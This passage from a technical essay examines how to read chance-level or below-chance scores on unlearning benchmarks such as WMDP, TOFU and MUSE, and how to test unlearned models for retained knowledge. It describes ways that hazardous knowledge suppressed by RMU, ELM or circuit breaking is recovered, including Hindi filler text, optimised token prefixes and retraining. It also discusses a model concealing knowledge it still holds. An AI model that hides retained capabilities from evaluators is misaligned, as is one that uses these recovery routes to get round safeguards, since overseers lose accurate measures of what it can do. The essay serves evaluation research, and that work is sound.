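Unlearning could bring the problem back on other questions. Suppose a base model's knowledge of a fact adds 5 to the log-probability of the right answer, while a common misconception adds 2 to one of the wrong ones, so the model answers correctly. If unlearning removes all 5 and leaves the misconception, the model chooses the misconception every time. Its accuracy on such questions falls from 100% to 0%, even though it has lost the fact completely. A high score before unlearning therefore doesn't rule out attraction to a wrong answer afterwards.

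One check is to replace the wrong options with less familiar ones. If a misconception caused the low score, accuracy should return to about 25%, but if the model is avoiding the right answer, accuracy should stay low whatever the wrong options are. Another check is to give the questions to a comparable model that never learned the material and see whether it picks the same wrong options.

### Questions that models have already failed

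Some test writers try out questions on a model and keep the ones it gets wrong. This can push the score of a model that lacks the tested knowledge below chance, even if no distractor is generally attractive. Suppose the model gets 250 of 1,000 questions right by luck. If the test writer discards 118 of those 250, the model has 132 right out of 882, which is 15%. If the writer discards all 250 and the model always picks its most probable answer, the model will repeat its errors and score 0%.

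TruthfulQA has a milder form of this selection. Lin and colleagues tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and removed those it consistently answered correctly. That left 437 questions. They wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. They report the average truth of the models' written answers on a scale from 0 to 1, for all 817 questions and for the untested 380. The figures for the 437 follow by subtraction:

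| Model | 437 questions selected with GPT-3 | 380 untested questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 175B | 0.14 | 0.284 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.24 | 0.287 |

The two models did about equally well on the untested questions, but GPT-3 did far worse on the questions selected with its own answers. Selection doesn't explain the whole trend. GPT-J belongs to a separate model family, and it still scored lower on the untested questions than the smallest model in that family, which scored 0.384.

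An evaluator should find out how the questions were chosen, and whether the choice involved the base model or a close relative. If it did, the evaluator should write new questions on the same subject and not select them by looking at a model's answers. Shuffling the options helps only if the model's original errors came from the options' letters or positions, because it doesn't remove errors caused by a preference for certain answer texts.

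### Wrong answer keys

Most tests have some mistakes in their answer keys. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber) lists unanswerable questions among the common flaws of multiple-choice datasets. For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues had two outside researchers check samples of the questions. One disagreed with the reference answers on 7% of 100 questions, and the other gave answers that counted as false on 6% of 250. Some of these disagreements were probably the checkers' mistakes.

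Scattered errors of this size can't bring a model below chance. Let t be the share of questions on which the model chooses the option that is really correct, and w the share on which the key is wrong. If the errors in the key and the model's own errors are unrelated and spread evenly over the options, the score is

a = ¼ + (t − ¼)(1 − 4w/3).

Errors in the answer key don't change the score of a model that guesses among four options, which stays at 25%. If a model knows enough to pick the correct answer more than a quarter of the time, these errors can bring its score below 25% only if more than three quarters of the key is wrong.

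A programming mistake can cause a below-chance score. If the answer file numbers the options from 1 and the scoring program counts from 0, every correct answer shifts by one place. A base model that answers 64% of the questions correctly would then score about 12%. Scoring the base model with the same program exposes the mistake.

Errors in the answer key can also cause a below-chance score when someone selects questions that a strong model fails. Suppose the key is wrong on 60 of 1,000 questions, and the model identifies the true answer 99% of the time. It will miss about 9 of the questions with a correct key and nearly all of those with a wrong one. Of the 69 questions it appears to fail, about 86% have a wrong key. A second model that identifies the true answer 90% of the time would score about 15% on them. This second model has the knowledge and gives the true answers, but the key marks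 most of them wrong. An expert can find such errors by answering a sample of the questions without seeing the key.

### The rank test

If the evaluator has access to probabilities, ranking the options in the existing test can help separate attraction to a distractor from avoidance of the right answer, without the work of writing new distractors or questions. An attractive distractor ranks first but does not by itself push the right answer below the other two options. If the model avoids the right answer, that answer should rank last.

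The evaluator averages the log-probability of each option's text over the four rotations so that letter bias doesn't affect the ranking, then sorts the options from most to least probable. The evaluator then counts how often the correct option ranks first, second, third and fourth.

Take the 1,000 questions with an accuracy of 15%, and assume that this is also the accuracy after averaging. In both explanations, the model has no information on 600 questions, so the right answer comes in each place about 150 times. The other 400 make the difference:

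- If one distractor attracts, the right answer can't come first. It is equally likely to come second, third or fourth, which adds about 133 to each of those counts. The totals are 150, 283, 283 and 283.
- If the model knows the right answer and avoids it, all 400 go to fourth place. The totals are 150, 150, 150 and 550.

The two patterns are easy to tell apart. Under attraction, the right answer should come last on about a third of the 850 questions where it isn't first, or about 283 questions, with a 95% range of about 256 to 310. A count of 550 is far above that range. The test can also detect a small amount of avoidance mixed with attraction. If the model avoided the right answer on 50 of the 400 questions and was attracted to a distractor on the other 350, we would expect the right answer to come last about 317 times, which is also above the range.

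Chen and colleagues counted how often their model ranked the right answer first, second, third and last on 120 questions, before and after unlearning. Before unlearning, the counts were 77, 31, 11 and 1. Afterwards, they were 19, 36, 36 and 29. If avoidance had reduced the first-place count to 19, the expected counts would have been 19, 19, 19 and 63. The actual counts look much more like attraction. However, they were measured with the options in their original order, so the attraction could have been to a letter or position. That would fit the rise in accuracy to 27.7% after the options were rotated.

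The test assumes that a distractor attracts without revealing anything about the other options, and that avoidance sends the right answer all the way to the bottom. Other behaviour on the 400 questions can produce the same counts:

| What happens on the 400 questions | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Knows those answers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One distractor attracts | 150 | 283 | 283 | 283 | no |
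| The model moves a known answer to a random lower place | 150 | 283 | 283 | 283 | yes |
| The model puts a known answer last | 150 | 150 | 150 | 550 | yes |
| All three distractors sound more plausible than the truth | 150 | 150 | 150 | 550 | no |
| One distractor narrowly beats a known answer | 150 | 550 | 150 | 150 | yes |

Equal counts in the last three places therefore don't prove ignorance. A large count in last place doesn't prove avoidance either, since a true answer can rank last simply because it sounds odd. Selection can also produce the same pattern as attraction. For example, removing 118 lucky answers from a guesser's results leaves counts of 132, 250, 250 and 250, which have the same proportions as the first row.

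A mixture of causes is even harder to identify. Counts of 150, 250, 250 and 350 would fit a model that avoids 100 correct answers it has retained and is misled by one distractor on 300 questions. They would also fit a model that has retained nothing, if the correct answer seems less plausible than all three distractors on 100 questions. Only a comparison with a model that never learned the material can distinguish these two cases.

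### Information that unlearning adds

Even when a model does avoid the right answers, it may have learned to do so during unlearning. Deeb and Roger's method makes this possible because it trains the model on a false statement for each wrong option. Choosing those statements requires knowing the right answer, so the training data identify it as the only option left out.

A model could score below chance on a fact it never learned. For example, it may never have learned when the World Health Organization was founded, but its developers, who know the year was 1948, train it on the statement that it was 1949. The model is then more likely to choose the false year, and its choice reveals the true one just as it would if the model had known the date before.

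In Deeb and Roger's notation, the original weights θ had no information about the answer Y, so I(θ, Y) = 0. After unlearning, I(U(θ), Y) can be as high as one bit. An unlearning method that used only the weights could not have added this information, but this one also uses statements that depend on Y. Any information about the answer in the new weights therefore came from those statements, not from knowledge the model retained.

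Like training on wrong answers, gradient ascent can push accuracy below chance. Applying it to a true statement makes that statement less probable, whether or not the model had learned it. If the false alternatives stay as probable as they were, the model will then pick the true one less often than chance.

Where the information came from matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the original knowledge survived, but not to someone trying to extract the answers. In the discussion below Roger's essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, one reply points out that if every Harry Potter fact were replaced by its opposite, an attacker could easily undo the replacement.

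An evaluator can learn what the unlearning taught by changing the wrong options. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* includes a multiple-choice version of its yes-or-no test, in which each question has one false answer from the unlearning data. An evaluator could also leave out every false answer used in training. If accuracy then returns to 25%, the model had mainly learned to favour particular false statements. If accuracy stays below chance, the model gives the true answer itself a lower probability, but gradient ascent could also cause this.

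To find out whether the information was there before unlearning, the evaluator needs questions that the unlearning never used. Before unlearning, the developers split the facts at random into two halves and train on only one, so the unlearning data contain no true or false statements about the other. If the model also avoids the right answers about the unused half, it must be drawing on something it had already learned. Unlearning has trained it to avoid right answers in general, including those it still retains.

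For a base model that scored 60% on both halves, three possible results are:

| Score on facts used in unlearning | Score on held-out facts | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | The model had information about the held-out answers before unlearning and still has it. |
| 10% | 25% | The unlearning data could explain all the avoidance. The model may have lost its earlier knowledge or may still hide it. |
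| 10% | 60% | Unlearning did not spread to the held-out facts. The low score on the other half could have either source. |

The first result is evidence of retained knowledge only if the evaluator has ruled out the other causes, because attractive distractors or a faulty answer key would affect both halves.

The two halves must also be independent, so that false statements about one fact don't reveal another. Deeb and Roger built a set of random names and birth years with this property. They took a model that had never seen the birth years, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. The best accuracy they could get was 31.2%. (Their own evaluation divides the facts differently: unlearning covers all of them, and only the later retraining leaves some out.)

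With random birth years, the developers could also test the second result directly by applying the same unlearning method to a model that was never trained on those years. If this model's accuracy on them also falls to 10%, the unlearning data alone are enough to produce the avoidance. If it stays at 25%, the avoidance in the original model probably depended on knowledge it had before unlearning.

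## Finding the score of a model that never learned the material

A model that has never seen a set of random birth years scores about 25% on four-option questions about them, because nothing else it knows can help. But most tests cover real subjects, where a model can beat 25% without the knowledge being tested. The ignorance baseline is the score of a comparable model that never learned the material. If that baseline is 40%, an unlearned model that scores 25% has lost more than its knowledge of the material.

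### How an ignorant model beats 25%

A model can answer some multiple-choice questions without having learned the material, because the wording of the options reveals the answer. One question in TOFU, an unlearning test about 200 invented authors, asks how Carmen Montenegro uses her Chilean background in her novels. In the correct option, she writes about Chile's history and culture. In the other five, she draws on Italian Renaissance art, Japanese gardens, Egyptian myths, Russian folklore or the Australian outback, and each option adds that this is a mistake or doesn't fit her background. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports that Gemma 2 9B scored well above 63% on such questions without any training on the authors, whereas guessing among six options would give 17%.

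Cues of this kind are called shortcuts, and WMDP's biology questions contain subtler ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, probably because test writers add qualifications to the right answer to make it strictly true. The paper also reports a choices-only test, in which a model sees the four options but not the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

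A model may use knowledge of biology to get a high choices-only score. For example, one question asks what an enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate, and only one of the four options is a true statement about that enzyme. A reader who knows some virology can pick it without seeing the question. General knowledge also helps on complete questions by ruling out some of the wrong options.

Some questions in a test of dangerous knowledge are harmless, so a model that unlearned only the dangerous part would still be able to answer them.

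### Models that never read the texts

The direct way to find the baseline is to train a model without the material. O'Brien and colleagues did this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens that were half web text and half academic and instruction-following text. They trained the unfiltered model only far enough to reach 50% on WMDP biology and used the rest of their computing budget on filters rather than on building stronger models.

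Both filters used a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 15,231 of the papers WMDP supplies for unlearning biology. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained. The strong filter removed every document that contained two or more of them, which was 8.4% of the web documents (about 35 million) and 9.4% of the documents in the final mixture. The weak filter treated the web text the same way, but in the final mixture it removed only the flagged documents that a trained classifier also judged to be on the subject, about 5% of the total.

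The team then split the 1,273 biology questions into two groups. They called 405 of them shortcut questions, because all three larger models had answered them correctly without seeing the question, and considered the other 868 more robust. They also tried text scoring without listing the options in the prompt, on the 1,076 questions that make sense in that form. All scores are percentages.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | Other 868 questions | Text scoring, 1,076 questions |
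| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |

The figures for the strong filter are slightly inconsistent. Its scores on the two groups amount to 199 and 301 correct answers, and 500 out of 1,273 is 39.3%, not 39.9%, a difference of only eight questions. Elsewhere the paper gives 35.4% for the same filter on the 868 questions. The other two rows are consistent.

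With ordinary scoring, the filtered models, which were trained on almost nothing about the subject, scored about 40%, at least 14 points above chance. The unfiltered model scored 27.8 points above chance, so about half of its apparent dangerous knowledge was not knowledge of the subject.

The formula for knowledge that shows in the answers changes accordingly. If a model answers a share k of the questions from knowledge and scores the baseline b on the rest, its accuracy is

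a = k + (1 − k)b, so k = (a − b)/(1 − b).

With b = 25%, the unfiltered model's 52.8% implies that it knew 37% of the answers. With b = 40%, it knew about 21%.

### What the filtered models still had to go on

The filtered models still scored above chance after the shortcut questions were removed. They scored 34.7% and 33.9% on the remaining 868 questions, where random guessing would usually give between 22.1% and 27.9%.

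One reason could be that many shortcuts remain. The team removed a question only if all three larger models had answered it without seeing it, so a cue that two of them used and the third missed stayed in. Their overall scores show how much was left:

| Model, shown only the options | Correct out of 1,273 | Minus the 405 removed | Score on the other 868 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 696 | 291 | 33.5% |
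| Llama 4 Scout | 654 | 249 | 28.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 638 | 233 | 26.8% |

Llama 3.3 would thus score almost as well on the "robust" questions without reading them as the filtered models did after reading them. These figures are, if anything, a little low, because some of the removed questions were ones the three models had simply guessed correctly. Cues in the options could account for all of the filtered models' remaining margin over chance.

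That doesn't prove they do. Llama 3.3 has ten times as many parameters and had no such filter on its training data, so it can recognise true statements about viruses that a filtered model can't. OLMo's 26.8% is within the range expected from guessing, which suggests a weaker model gets little from the remaining options. There seems to be no published choices-only score for the filtered models. One would be easy to obtain and would show how much of the 34% comes from the options.

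Picking the right option without seeing the question also seems to depend in part on knowing biology. Filtering out biology texts lowered the models' scores by 24 and 17 points on the shortcut questions, but by only 8 or 9 points on the others. If the shortcuts had depended only on length or style, filtering should hardly have changed the scores on those questions.

Text scoring gives the best evidence that little of the remaining margin is target knowledge. On the 868 questions, the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. If that half came from knowledge of the dangerous material, they should also keep about half of the margin under text scoring and score near 31%. They scored 24.4% and 26.8%, both within the range expected by chance. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but it is consistent with the filtered models gaining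 their margin mainly from seeing the options side by side.

The same effect appears in models that nobody filtered for this purpose. Gemma 3 4B scored 61.0% on the full set, eight points above the team's unfiltered model, but the two scored almost the same under text scoring (36.2% and 36.3%).

An ignorant model's score can evidently rise without the model learning anything true about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the WMDP papers so that their advanced biology was false, then trained filtered models on the result. They expected scores to fall, but scores often rose. Since false statements can't teach the right answers, the team suspects that the biology-themed text made the models better at exploiting cues in the test.

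### Scoring 25% where ignorance scores 40%

Suppose an unlearned model scores 25% on WMDP biology, which is usually interpreted as perfect forgetting of the subject. A similar model that never learned the subject would score about 40%, because it could still make informed guesses. The unlearned model has lost the ability to make those guesses too, and losing the dangerous facts doesn't explain that.

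The likely explanations are suppression and damage. RMU, for example, may leave the later layers unable to compare the options. A strong letter bias would also override the cues. In either case, the knowledge may or may not still be in the weights, because a method that destroys a model's ability to read a question may also have destroyed the facts. If the baseline is right, a score of 25% does rule out a clean removal that changed nothing else.

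In the original RMU results, the three unlearned models scored 31% to 34% on biology. These scores are above chance, which suggests that some knowledge survived. They are also well below the filtered models' 39% to 41%, which suggests that RMU did more than remove knowledge. Both can be true. If the three RMU models had never learned the material, they would probably have scored even higher than the filtered models, because they were stronger to begin with and should be better at guessing.

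A model can fall from an ignorance baseline of 40% to 25% by no longer using cues, which doesn't require knowing which option is right. A score below the baseline is therefore not evidence that the model is avoiding correct answers.

Even a score reliably below 25% can reflect trivial information. The longest option is right on 46% of the biology questions, which leaves 54% for the other three, or 18% each on average. A model that never chooses the longest option and picks at random among the rest would score about 18%, far below the 22.6% that chance can explain. By the bound k ≥ 1 − 4p, it would have information about the right answer on at least 28% of the questions, but only about the answer's length. A damaged model could score this way under raw text scoring, which favours short options.

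O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, an unlearning method that adds small trainable matrices at several layers of a finished model. It trains them so that activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to their original one, while activations on harmless text stay the same. The unfiltered model scored lower on the 868 questions after circuit breaking than models trained with either filter did. If lower accuracy always meant better unlearning, circuit breaking would rank above filtering.

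The team then trained all the models further on WikiText, a collection of general text unrelated to the tested biology. The circuit-broken model's scores on the biology questions quickly rose again, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models are a useful control because they never learned the material. If WikiText had taught the answers, or merely taught the models to take tests, the filtered models should have improved too. The circuit-broken model must therefore have had the knowledge all along, and circuit breaking had lowered its score by suppressing that knowledge.

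A further test separated ignorance from an impaired ability to answer. The team had a model write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the tested models each question together with its abstract, which contained the answer. A model that merely lacks a fact can find it in the abstract. The filtered models did well, but after circuit breaking they tended to fail.

Matching the baseline doesn't prove removal either. A model could score 40% by answering a fifth of the questions from knowledge and guessing blindly on the rest. Comparing scores on the shortcut questions with scores on the others helps detect this. The filtered models scored 49% and 57% on the shortcut questions and 34% to 35% on the others. If an unlearned version of the same base model scores 40% on both groups, it has reached the same total in a different way. With 405 questions, chance can move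 a score about 5 points either way, so a gap between 40% and 49% is large enough to notice.

### Did the filtered models really lack the knowledge?

If the filter missed some of the dangerous material and the models learned it, the 40% baseline would be higher than the score of a model that never learned any of it.

Some of the material probably got through. On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the documents on the subject, but many of those were the same kind of scientific papers that the terms came from, or rewritten versions of them. A news story or forum post could state a tested fact with only one listed term, or none, and the filter would keep it. In the final mixture, the weak filter also let through any document that the classifier approved.

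Text scoring limits how much this can matter. For the strong filter, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 27%, which corresponds to knowing about 3% of the answers. For the weak filter, it is about 29%, or 6%. (Text scoring misses some knowledge, though. By the same formula, the unfiltered model knew only 15%.)

Another check is to train the models further, because knowledge that is merely hidden tends to come back quickly. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Knowledge did come back quickly after circuit breaking, while the filtered models resisted the training better than any of the others. The later conference version, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), adds a run in which the weakly filtered model was trained on about 150 million tokens of the removed documents, using the 80,000 that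 the team's classifier rated as most relevant. This raised the model's scores less than the same amount of text from the WMDP papers did. The team expects that a developer with everything the filter had removed could raise them further.

The 40% figure could instead be too low if filtering made the models worse in other ways. The list of terms was deliberately broad. When the labelled test set included web pages, more than half of the documents the list flagged were off-topic. The filtered models therefore missed a lot of ordinary biology, some of which would have helped them guess. They were also trained on a little of their data more than once to reach 550 billion tokens.

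Filtering hardly reduced general ability, however. The unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU, against 43.2% with the strong filter and 44.8% with the weak one. The team also tested whether the filter had removed so many exam-style texts that the models could no longer handle the multiple-choice format. They trained two of the models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing anything that contained the listed terms. The unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% on the 868 questions, and the weakly filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap between them barely changed, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain it.

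The four combinations of filters that the team tried scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on the 868 questions, a spread that luck alone could produce. Such similar scores make it less likely that the result was an accident of one training run. About 40% on the full set is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a model of this size and quality would score if it had never learned the material, with errors in both directions. A model that is better at spotting cues would score higher without knowing more about pathogens.

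### Cybersecurity and the meaning of "the material"

Nobody seems to have published a filtered model for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, so estimates of that baseline rest on the questions themselves. The estimate in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* comes from a sample of 128 questions, of which a human rater judged 20 to be harmless. One asks which command changes the permissions of a file. Gemma 2 9B scored 58% on the whole test before unlearning. If it keeps that accuracy on the harmless questions and guesses on the other 108, it scores

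(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20)/128 = 30%.

The harmless questions tend to be easy, so 58% may be too low for them. If the model gets all 20 right, the estimate is 37%, the same as its score after the paper's own unlearning method. Because the sample has 128 questions, the true share of harmless ones could be from about 10% to 23%. That puts the lower estimate between 28% and 33% and the higher one between 33% and 42%. Both estimates assume that the dangerous questions contain no shortcuts.

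The same calculation for the three RMU models gives a striking match:

| Model | Before RMU | Estimated floor | After RMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% | 28.0% | 28.2% |
| Yi-34B | 49.7% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% | 29.2% | 30.8% |

The margin over 25% after RMU could come entirely from harmless questions that a model should still get right, or it could come from dangerous questions if the model no longer knows the answers to the harmless ones. An evaluator can't tell which from the total scores, and would have to label the questions and score the harmless ones separately.

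These estimates are for a model that never learned the dangerous parts of the subject. An unlearning method that works from a set of documents may aim only to make the model behave as if it had never read them, and that aim can have a very different baseline. *SHRED* used a keyword search that matched 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions to WMDP's supplied texts, then examined five of the matches closely. Only one was a real overlap, a command for setting up an attack tool. In another, the word "special" in an answer about passwords had matched "specially" in a text about graphics memory. The paper concludes that the texts teach roughly 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity answers, but five matches are far too few to support such a narrow range.

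If the documents contain 15% of the answers, and Zephyr-7B knew those as often as the rest, forgetting all of them would lower its score by only about 3 points, from 44% to 41%. *SHRED*'s own method lowered the score by 3 to 5 points. A drop that small could mean that the model forgot nearly everything in the documents but almost nothing else about the subject. RMU lowered the score to 28.2%, a much larger drop than forgetting the documents could explain. *SHRED* attributes such drops to a disruption of reasoning about the whole domain.

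For biology, O'Brien and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they searched the entire training set for material on the subject instead of leaving out only the WMDP papers. Their 40% is an estimate of how a model would score if it had never learned the subject from any source.

### Retrained models on other tests

Several unlearning tests come with a retrained model, which makes the comparison routine. *SHRED* uses three of them: TOFU, MUSE (news articles and Harry Potter chapters) and Hubble, which has 8-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. These tests don't use lettered options. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, the measure is the average probability that a model gives to the correct answer, and the last column is the same measure for material the model should have kept:

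| Model | Forgotten material | Kept material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.594 | 0.669 |
| Retrained without the chapters | 0.289 | 0.745 |
| After NPO | 0.250 | 0.446 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.030 | 0.196 |
| After RMU | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The retrained model scores far above zero because the original training data of its starting point, Llama 2, probably included Harry Potter material, and because some answers are easy to guess. Gradient ascent and RMU score far below the retrained model because they also damaged or destroyed the model's other knowledge, as the last column shows. Some papers reward the lowest forgetting score, which would make these two methods look best, but *SHRED* marks any score below 30% of the retrained model's as severe over-unlearning.

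Retrained models also show how a model responds to open-ended questions about material it was never trained on. When asked for the birth date of an invented author, the TOFU model trained without his data gave a plausible wrong date. Two unlearned models responded differently. The one trained to refuse replied that it couldn't provide the information, and the one trained with gradient difference repeated the same piece of text about 60 times.

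The largest models have no public baseline. Some developers say they filter dangerous material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues note that none gives precise details of what it removed or how it measured the result.

### Choosing a baseline when retraining is impossible

Few evaluators can train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch to check one score, but O'Brien and colleagues have released theirs, trained on filtered and unfiltered data. An evaluator can test an unlearning method by applying it to the unfiltered model and comparing the result with the filtered ones, which have the same architecture and nearly the same training. This tests the method rather than the particular model the evaluator cares about, but it is the closest thing to a controlled experiment that doesn't take much compute. If the method takes the unfiltered model to 25% on the full biology set,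 it has lowered the score further than filtering did.

For a different base model, the evaluator has to estimate. These are the available reference points for WMDP biology with ordinary letter scoring:

| Reference | Score | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 25% | ignores cues and general knowledge |
| Filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models | 39% to 41% | weaker than most models that people unlearn |
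| Always choosing the longest option | 46% | a model need not follow the rule |
| Larger models shown only the options | 50% to 55% | they use their own knowledge of biology |

The filtered models kept between 51% and 58% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. If the same were true of Zephyr-7B, which scored 63.7% before unlearning, its baseline would be between 45% and 48%. This is a guess from a single family of models and could easily be several points off, but 25% still seems a poor target for Zephyr-7B.

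A choices-only test of the base model is also worth running. It takes no more compute than the ordinary test and measures how well the model can answer from the options alone. The result can be too high as a baseline, since the base model recognises true statements that a model that never learned the material wouldn't. It can also be too low, because a model that never learned the material would still have the question to work from. If the base model scores 26% without the questions, shortcuts are not a serious problem, although general knowledge still could be. If it scores 50%, then 25% is almost certainly the wrong reference.

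Distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's outputs, is a form of retraining that takes less compute. O'Brien and colleagues cite a proof of concept by Lee and colleagues that combined distillation with filtered data, but only for models of up to 500 million parameters. For recent facts, the baseline can be an older, similarly capable model whose training data ends before the facts became known.

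The alternative is to change the test until the baseline is close to 25%. The cleanest choice is to test random facts that the developers teach the model themselves, although these may be easier to unlearn than knowledge from thousands of scattered documents. For existing questions, the evaluator can use text scoring without listing the options, which brought the filtered models to between 24% and 27%. This format is slightly less sensitive. The unfiltered model scored only 36.3%, which left 11 points between full knowledge and none, compared with about 13 points between the same models on the full set with the options listed. However, the reference no longer depends on how good a model is at taking tests.

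## Testing a chance-level model for retained knowledge

A model can match the ignorance baseline under every order of the options and still have the knowledge in its weights, as the Concealer does. More questions of the same kind won't reveal that knowledge, so the evaluator has to score the outputs differently, reword the questions, look inside the model, or change the model itself. It makes sense to try these methods in that order. Rescoring can't add knowledge to the model, but it misses any knowledge that doesn't reach the output. Retraining reveals far more, but it may also teach the model some of the knowledge being tested.

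Several teams have run these tests on the same published model, Zephyr-7B after RMU, which scores about 30% on WMDP biology. Their results conflict on whether the model has lost its knowledge of the subject.

### Scoring the same questions differently

The evaluator can score the same questions by answer letter, by option text and by what the model writes. If the knowledge is missing under only one of these scoring rules, that rule caused the low score.

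Jang and colleagues compared letter scoring with written answers. The RMU model often writes something other than a letter, so they divided the questions by whether its most probable next token was one:

| Most probable next token | Share of questions | Accuracy with letter scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C or D | 37% | 38.9% |
| Anything else | 63% | 25.2% |

If the model had retained the answers and its gibberish only hid them, letter scoring should have given high accuracy in the second row. But 25.2% on about 800 questions is what guessing would give. The 38.9% is above chance but close to what the filtered models scored on the whole test without having learned the subject. Jang and colleagues conclude that letter probabilities reveal little more than written answers do. That seems right for this model, but both kinds of answer come from its last layer, so they will agree whenever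 the knowledge doesn't reach that layer.

The scoring rule matters more once an evaluator intervenes in the model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports that retraining brought unlearned models close to the base model's accuracy with letter scoring but not with text scoring, especially after NPO. Adding an optimised string of tokens before each question raised accuracy to 53.9% with letter scoring, but only to 26.3% when the model had to write its answer.

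The same paper measured how few added tokens could make a model give the right answer. When the right letter only had to score higher than the other three letters, RMU and NPO made this slightly harder than in the base model. When it had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, both made it much harder. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU made it harder and NPO made it easier. An evaluator who used only one of these criteria could therefore rank the methods wrongly for the use that matters.

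A high score under any scoring rule shows that information about the right option reaches the output, provided that a comparable model without the knowledge scores lower under the same rule. This control is needed because each rule has its own baseline. The filtered models scored about 40% on WMDP biology by letter and about 25% by text, and a model without the knowledge would rarely produce the right answer when writing freely. The base model should be rescored in the same way, since it may write poor answers too.

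### Rewording the questions

Unlearning may have suppressed knowledge only for prompts that resemble the data used for unlearning. Jang and colleagues tested the RMU model on 18 rewordings of the biology questions, including translations, versions without technical terms, and versions with irrelevant text added in front. Accuracy with letter scoring ranged from 26.2% to 34.2%, compared with 30.7% on the original questions.

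ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) did much worse. Filler text in Hindi brought back a large part of what models had supposedly lost:

| Model | Original questions | With Hindi filler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B after ELM | 30.2% | 55.1% |
| Mistral-7B after ELM | 28.9% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3-8B after ELM | 34.5% | 59.2% |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 30.7% | 30.1% |

The filler is placeholder prose unrelated to biology, so it can't have taught the models the answers. They must have had most of this knowledge already. English and Latin filler raised the score of Zephyr-7B after ELM only to 35.2% and 37.8%, and nobody seems to know why Hindi works so much better. An evaluator who tried only English would have missed most of the effect.

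A negative result is weak evidence here because it covers only the wordings someone thought of. A positive result needs the same wording tested on the base model and on a model without the knowledge, because a reworded question may simply be easier. An evaluator who tries 18 wordings and reports the best one should also allow for the possibility that it scored well by luck.

### Reading the activations

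A linear probe looks for the answer before it reaches the output. The evaluator records the activations h at one layer when the model has read a question, then trains a small classifier that gives each option k a score

s_k = w_k · h + b_k

and picks the option with the highest score. The evaluator fits the weights w_k and the constants b_k on some of the questions, using their correct answers, and tests the probe on the others. The language model itself doesn't change.

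The probe must be tested on held-out questions. An activation in a large model contains thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred questions can fit them perfectly even if the activations contain no information about the answers. The test questions must also differ in substance from the training questions. Deeb and Roger found pairs of WMDP questions about the same fact, including two about one program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If a pair is split between the training and test sets, the probe could get the test question right by learning the training question.

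If the probe does well on new questions, the activations contain information that distinguishes the right option, though this could be a cue such as the option's length. The main control is a probe trained the same way on a model that never learned the material. A second control probe, trained on shuffled answers, should score at chance. If it doesn't, there is a leak between the training and test questions.

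Jang and colleagues trained probes at different layers and found no meaningful information in the RMU model. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, got a similar result with the logit lens, which needs no training. The logit lens takes the model's last step, which turns activations into token scores, and applies it to the activations of an earlier layer. Accuracy at the best layer was 66.2% in the base model and 31.8% after RMU.

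They also ran the lens on a version of Zephyr-7B trained to refuse questions about the subject. Refusal training is not thought to remove knowledge, so this model tests whether the lens can find knowledge that is missing from a model's answers. Accuracy was 27.9% with ordinary prompting and 48.2% with the lens, which shows that it can. The lens found almost no such knowledge after RMU.

### Why a failed probe doesn't clear the weights

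Activations depend on both the weights and the prompt. A fact can be stored in the weights without affecting the activations if the computation doesn't retrieve it.

Suppose a late layer stores a fact by adding (u · h)v to the activations, where h is the layer's input, u is a fixed direction, and v points towards the right answer. Before unlearning, a question on the subject produces an input along u, so the layer adds a multiple of v that a probe can detect. RMU changes three early layers so that the same question produces a large activation in a random direction. Now u · h is small relative to the size of h, so a probe at any later layer can't detect v among the other activations, although u and v are unchanged in the weights.

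A random direction is very unlikely to match u by accident. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, show that for a random unit vector r and a fixed unit vector u in d dimensions, |u · r| is at most ε with a probability of at least

1 − 2 exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2),

as long as ε isn't too small. With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the probability of a closer match is below one in 100 million.

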